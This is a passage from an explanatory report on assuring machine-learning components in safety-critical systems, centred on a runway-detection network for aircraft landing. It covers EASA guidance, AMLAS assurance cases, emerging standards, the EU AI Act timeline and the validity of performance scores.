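Protecting logs from tampering can also conflict with deleting personal data. Suppose a car's camera records a passer-by, who later asks the company to delete the image. If the image is part of a log in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one, deleting it breaks the chain of fingerprints. Engineers can instead store the image separately and put only its fingerprint in the log. They calculate this fingerprint with a secret random number so that outsiders can't test guesses against it. The company can then delete the image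 and the number without breaking the chain, but nobody can use the image as evidence after that.

Explanations can also reveal what a company wants to keep secret. The linear model for landing distance adds 8 metres per knot of speed and 100 metres for a wet runway. One explanation that shows how strongly the output responds to each input reveals both numbers. More complicated models reveal less per explanation, but *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes an experiment with an image classifier in which explanations cut the number of queries needed to make an accurate copy by about 99%.

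Their survey of 25 studies also describes how explanations can help an attacker work out whether a person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct private details about someone from an explanation written for that person. Turning off the explanation feature doesn't remove every risk, because an attacker can sometimes compute explanations from the model's ordinary answers. The survey found no defence that works in every situation.

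Some defences, however, reduce privacy leaks while keeping explanations almost as useful. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reduced leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, mainly by adding noise to the explanations or removing extreme values. On average, the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their measured usefulness. But the paper also presents an attack that extracted up to 74.9% more information than an earlier one, so defences that seem adequate against current attacks may fail against later ones.

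*Explanations Leak* (2026) treats privacy, accuracy and the quality of explanations as three competing objectives. For instance, adding noise during training can hide individual records but may make the model less accurate. A company can avoid part of the conflict by giving different people different access. It might show exact explanations to an accredited auditor on its premises and slightly blurred ones to customers, though this wouldn't help if the auditor's copy leaked.

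Privacy is a minor problem for the runway network because its images show tarmac and grass. Security is a more serious problem, because an attacker with the network's weights could use them to search for a dangerous patch of paint, as an auditor would. Keeping the weights secret isn't enough, since an attacker might extract them from the equipment.

### Resilience and verifiability

If the camera's lens slowly yellows with age, the runway network could adjust its own weights to compensate. The guidance would stay accurate for longer, making the system more resilient. But the proofs and test flights cover only the original weights. If the network changes after every landing, only the first flight uses the version that engineers checked, and an investigator needs a record of every version.

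EASA's guidance avoids this problem by covering only frozen networks, but recovery is slower as a result. When a frozen network meets conditions it can't handle, developers have to collect images, retrain it, test it and obtain approval again. Until then, the aircraft must rely on its fallback.

Engineers can allow some adaptation by proving a requirement for a whole range of settings. Take the two-neuron example again, but multiply each ReLU by an adjustable number *k*:

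*y* = 1 − *k* ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − *k* ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

With inputs between 0.2 and 0.8, only one ReLU can be active at a time, and its output never exceeds 0.6. For positive *k*, the lowest output is therefore 1 − 0.6*k*, which stays above 0.2 when *k* is below 4/3. Engineers could prove this once and let the system choose any *k* between 1 and 1.3, with a simple check that rejects other values.

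This would be much harder for a network with millions of adjustable weights, because the bounds would have to allow for all of them changing at once. It is more practical to freeze the network and let the system adjust only a few numbers, such as a colour correction applied to the input image. Engineers could also verify separate networks for day and night and let the aircraft switch between them. Each additional network needs its own tests, so this kind of resilience uses part of the verification budget.

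Resilience can also reduce how much engineers have to verify. For example, an aircraft could follow a rule to abandon the landing if the position from the camera differs from the satellite position by more than 50 metres. The rule takes only a few lines of ordinary code, and engineers can assure it by traditional methods. If the rule and the escape manoeuvre work, they limit the harm a large error can do, even if nobody can verify the network. The network could even adapt in flight, provided it can't change this safeguard.

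### Laws, methods and costs

An engineer who meets one of these conflicts needs to know whether to look for a way around it. A single system with both properties would show that the conflict is not a law, because a law would hold for every possible method. If no such system exists but no theorem rules one out, the conflict may come from the limits of present methods. If engineers can have both properties by spending more, the conflict is a matter of cost.

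| Conflict | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | A law for some overlapping data; otherwise probably present methods |
| Verifiability and accuracy | Mostly present methods |
| Explainability and accuracy | Often little or no conflict for tabular data; unsettled for images and language |
| Auditability and privacy | A law when the evidence is itself private; otherwise mostly cost |
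| Auditability and security | Mostly cost, though no defence is complete |
| Adaptation and verifiability | A law for unlimited adaptation; a matter of cost within proven limits |

The outlook for robustness is less hopeful than Yang and colleagues' argument suggests, because a robust classifier may exist that no one can learn from a realistic amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs tasks where this happens. The sign of one number in each input always gives the right answer, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but a small change to the input can flip that sign. The other numbers also determine the answer, and small changes don't affect the answer they give, but the rule linking them to it is an arbitrary code. With 30 two-valued numbers, the code has about a billion combinations, and seeing the answers for some of them doesn't help a learner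 predict the rest.

Real images are surely less arbitrary than that, so better methods may still close much of the gap. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) mentions Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that robust training loses accuracy because the models are too simple. If so, larger models should help, but they would need more computing power on the aircraft, so part of the conflict would become one between robustness and computing power.

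Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier compares distances, and changing an image can't change any distance by more than the size of the change. The certificate formula for networks with a known *L* relies on the same kind of limit, so a classifier for well-separated classes could in principle be accurate, robust and easy to certify. The NP-completeness of verification doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the worst case.

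No comparable theorem exists for explainability. Any accurate description of what runways look like may be too long for a person to read, in which case no fully readable model could match a good network, but nobody has proved this. Rudin has proposed barring opaque models from decisions that deeply affect lives unless their users can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would exclude opaque models from almost all such decisions.

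As written, the rule seems too strict, since failing to find a readable model doesn't prove that none exists. A regulator could instead require a company to try several readable methods, let an independent team try as well, and report the difference in accuracy. For loan decisions, this test might often favour the readable model. For a runway camera, it would probably favour the network, so the company would have to make up for the missing explanation with other evidence.

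The limit on adaptation is the firmest. If adaptation can give a network any weights, some of those weights would make it place every corner on the taxiway, so no proof can guarantee that the adapted network is accurate.

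## How do certifiers turn the properties into requirements?

When two properties conflict, somebody has to decide how much of each is enough for a particular product. Certifiers can publish a list of objectives that every company must meet, or they can ask each company for an assurance case and judge whether its argument is sound.

A list is easier to check and treats every company alike, but the people who write it have to foresee what matters. DO-178C is probably the best evidence in favour of lists. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under it. But that record leaves out crashes in which the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software that relied on a single sensor received false readings and repeatedly pushed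 the nose down. The software met its requirements, so the fault lay in the requirements and the design. In an assurance case, Boeing would have had to argue that one sensor was enough, and a sceptical reader might have noticed the problem.

### EASA's objectives

EASA groups the objectives in its 2024 concept paper into four building blocks:

- Trustworthiness analysis describes what the system does and for whom, and assesses its safety, security and ethics.
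- AI assurance covers the data, the training and the finished model, along with explanations for engineers and investigators.
- Human factors covers what pilots and other operators need, including explanations they can use.
- AI safety risk mitigation deals with risk that remains after the other work.

Every system needs the full trustworthiness analysis. How deep the other requirements go depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the system has. EASA distinguishes four levels of authority, and the table illustrates them with different versions of the runway network.

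| Level | Role of the AI | Possible runway version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Records worn runway paint for later study |
| 1 | Assists a person | Shows guidance to a pilot, who decides |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Guides an autopilot that the pilot can override |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot on board |

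A system with little authority can still be dangerous. The version that Daedalean flew is only Level 1, but EASA assumes that its failures could be hazardous.

As in DO-178C, more critical systems have more objectives and need more independent checks. At lower levels of criticality, the company can decide whether to meet certain objectives. Systems with more authority have further objectives, because a crew that supervises an autopilot must be able to notice, understand and override what it does.

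EASA wants to treat AI tools in the same proportionate way. Suppose a company uses an AI tool to mark the runway corners in its training images. If people independently check every mark, the tool may not need its own approval. If engineers rely on the marks without checking them, the company should qualify the tool, that is, show that it is dependable enough for that use.

Companies will meet some objectives only partly. Nobody can fully explain the runway network, for example, so engineers can't rule out every unintended behaviour. EASA expects the company to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, to add a layer of protection. This could be a runtime monitor, such as one that compares the network's output with a satellite position.

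This concession is sensible, because the alternative would be to reject nearly every neural network. But it relies heavily on the monitor, which has to catch errors that nobody could list beforehand. A company could also be tempted to skip difficult work on the network and promise that the monitor will catch the resulting errors. The certifier should therefore ask which objectives the company failed to meet, and which of the resulting errors the monitor can detect.

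### From guidance to rules

The concept paper isn't binding, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements written for a product that existing rules don't adequately cover.

Binding rules are some way off. On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be. The proposal also forbids safety-related systems from learning in operation, so a company has to retrain its network on the ground and document the change.

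The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that rules shouldn't give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, this second position would exclude the runway network, because investigators can track its inputs and outputs but can't usefully follow its processing. EASA's approach could allow the network if other evidence compensated for that limitation.

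The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the paper to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. A remote person can step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system can monitor it.

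The same summary describes a more contentious idea, called net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level it demands by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Suppose small aircraft have ten landing accidents per million approaches, and the runway network would prevent six but cause one. The total would fall to five, so keeping the network out for years while the company gathers more evidence also causes accidents. But the company would need good evidence for both the accidents prevented and the accidents caused before it could qualify for the lower level, which is meant to reduce the evidence it has to provide.

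### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building an assurance case for a learned component is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Each of its six stages gives engineers a template for part of the argument and a list of activities that produce the evidence.

1. Scoping. Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole landing system and work out what the network has to contribute. If the displayed position may be wrong by a certain distance, they decide how much of that error the network may cause.
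2. Safety requirements. They turn this allowance into something measurable, such as corners within ten pixels of their true positions, in haze as well as in clear air. They also have to argue that the new requirement preserves the intent of the original one.
3. Data. They specify, collect and check images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning. They train the network, test it internally, and record what they changed and why.
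5. Verification. Independent testers check the finished network against the safety requirements, with images the developers haven't used, formal proofs, or both.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the network in the landing system, test the two together, and plan how to detect and handle its errors in service.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues described a forerunner of this approach in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020). They stress that the claim should be about safety requirements, not the network's general performance. A network with 99.9% accuracy may still fail a requirement about the one situation where an error is dangerous.

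Here is how one claim about the runway network might look, with invented figures.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the operational design domain, all four corners are within ten pixels of their true positions in at least 99% of images |
| Context | The design domain, the exact weights, and an analysis showing that the landing system can tolerate ten pixels |
| Evidence | The claim's test passes on 99.9% of 20,000 images, from 400 approaches to runways that were not in the training data |
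| Reasons to trust the evidence | The developers never saw these images, and two people marked every corner |

An independent team then compares the marks with surveyed runway positions and finds that they are up to four pixels off. A predicted corner 10 pixels from its mark could therefore be 14 pixels from its true position. The team repeats the test with a limit of six pixels, so that any corner that passes is within 10 pixels of its true position. The pass rate falls to 99.6%, which still supports the claim.

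A reader could still object that a 0.4% failure rate over 20,000 images means 80 failures. Each approach supplied 50 images, so all 80 failures could come from two approaches, and the guidance would have been wrong for most of both. A company that only had to report its accuracy might never have noticed this possibility. The claim about images would be true but would be weak evidence that a landing is safe, so the company should replace it with a claim about whole approaches.

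*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies a related kind of assurance case beyond vehicles, to a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of UK airspace.

### Standards for aircraft, cars and industry

ED-324/ARP6983, the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing since their Statement of Concerns, follows the list approach. It treats the trained model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, the machine learning constituent. Development follows a W shape. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware it will run on. Existing standards such as DO-178C still cover conventional software. EASA is expected to recognise the new standard as an accepted means of complying with the rules.

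According to draft slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of their standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change afterwards. Companies can't use it for anything above Level C. The runway network, EASA's worked example, would probably need Level B, so the standard wouldn't cover it. Daedalean could try to redesign the system so that independent equipment stops wrong guidance before it reaches the pilot, but a certifier would have to agree that this justified a lower level for the network.

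The first issue of the standard also leaves out information security and human factors. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full international standard, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) still classes this one as an emerging standard. It adapts two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera, and ISO 21448 with dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken, such as the Uber car's failure to recognise a pedestrian in Tempe. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements, data, design, testing, safety analysis and monitoring on the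 road, and calls for the company to bring the results together in an assurance argument. This combination of a list and an argument seems better than either alone.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to cover functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, across many industries. The committee was still drafting it in 2025 and planned separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report that sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The runway network would probably be in Class II, because testers can measure its accuracy and engineers can add a monitor. The report also covers how a system uses the AI, since a model that makes safety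 decisions needs much more evidence than one that is reliably prevented from affecting them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's high-risk systems include the European Commission's examples of safety components in transport infrastructure, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. Article 12 on logging is followed by three articles that bear on the other properties:

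- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its purpose, its accuracy and how that was measured, and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and stop it.
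- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backups, and protected against attacks such as adversarial inputs and tampering with training data.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring explainability, but a company could satisfy much of it with a good manual. It requires information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". None of the three articles sets a numerical threshold, so "appropriate" accuracy could mean a different level for a landing aid than for a tool that ranks job applications.

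*Bounding the Black Box* contrasts this lack of verifiable thresholds with aviation. The comparison makes aviation look slightly better than it is, because its one-in-a-billion figure excludes software faults. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking the Act's idea of acceptable remaining risk to the older principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A company would then have to show the certifier why a further safety measure wasn't worth its cost, though the answer would still differ from product to product.

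The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, education and biometrics
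- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products

The Council of the EU's text also allows lawmakers to limit certain AI Act duties where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. Aviation is still handled separately, and the Act's requirements apply to aircraft through EASA's rules.

One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards weren't ready. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities assume that a company following it meets the corresponding duties, which is called a presumption of conformity. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that they had published one standard, on quality management, by 21 October 2026.

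That standard addresses Article 17, so it doesn't provide tests for Articles 13 to 15. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the standard's title means compliance with the Act, though readers may expect it to mean how good a system is. CEN published a draft of the standard for Article 14, on human oversight, in September 2026.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus has only given Brussels more time. Postponement seems fairer than enforcing duties before companies have agreed methods for meeting them, but it helps only if the standards arrive well before December 2027. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are written.

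Certifiers will still have decisions to make once the standards are finished. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that standards written for all industries can't set thresholds for each one. They can require a company to measure accuracy and justify its limit, but someone who knows about landings has to decide whether an error of ten pixels is acceptable.

### Does a score measure what its name suggests?

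SAE and EUROCAE's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". If so, assessing safety depends heavily on the performance score's construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

Suppose a company measures "robustness to weather" by adding random speckles to runway images, and the network scores 98%. Unlike speckles, rain on a lens smears whole regions and can hide a corner completely. The 98% may accurately measure resistance to speckles, but it isn't evidence about rain.

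*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found many such problems. Its 29 expert reviewers examined how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its questions and supported its conclusions. Many benchmarks claimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, even though small differences are often due to chance. If one model gets 80% of 500 questions right and another gets 82% of a similar set, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five.

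The review covers language models, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how many tests of aircraft equipment are flawed. But the same mistake is easy to make with any of the four properties because their names are so broad, as the competing scores for resilience showed.

People who rely on scores reply that an imperfect score can still show that a new version is worse than the last one, and that many of the faults can be fixed. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers define what they want to measure, choose representative questions, exclude unrelated difficulties such as awkward answer formats, and study the errors. Defenders of scores also argue that a certifier can often avoid broad terms, since "the corners stay within ten pixels in moderate rain" is much easier to test fairly than "the network is robust".

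That last reply is the most useful for engineers, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone still has to argue that ten pixels and moderate rain are the right conditions for a safe landing. Making that argument is validation, and better testing of the network can't replace it.

### Do assurance cases only look for support?

An assurance case is supposed to make that argument, but critics say the format encourages bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

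The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Many of the hazards on their list were still unresolved when they presented the work as complete.

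*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a similar incentive in AI, where organisations produce documents showing that nothing has gone wrong. It calls for evaluation by an institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that this is an argument against bad ones. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. Picardi and colleagues build in opposition by having a separate assurance team keep its own test images and search for rare, difficult ones. In Assurance 2.0, a later approach from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the people who build a case write down "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and answer each one. Lists of objectives are open to the same bias, since an engineer who expects a network to pass can also tick a box too easily.

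These replies are reasonable, but an independent team inside the company still works to the company's deadlines, and its members may know what their managers hope to hear. Writing down defeaters also helps only if somebody thinks of the right ones. A certifier can reduce both problems by bringing in outside reviewers and checking what the challenges changed. In the runway example, the independent team tightened the pixel limit, and a reader's objection led to the claim being replaced. If review leaves the case for a new network unchanged, the reviewers may not have challenged it enough.
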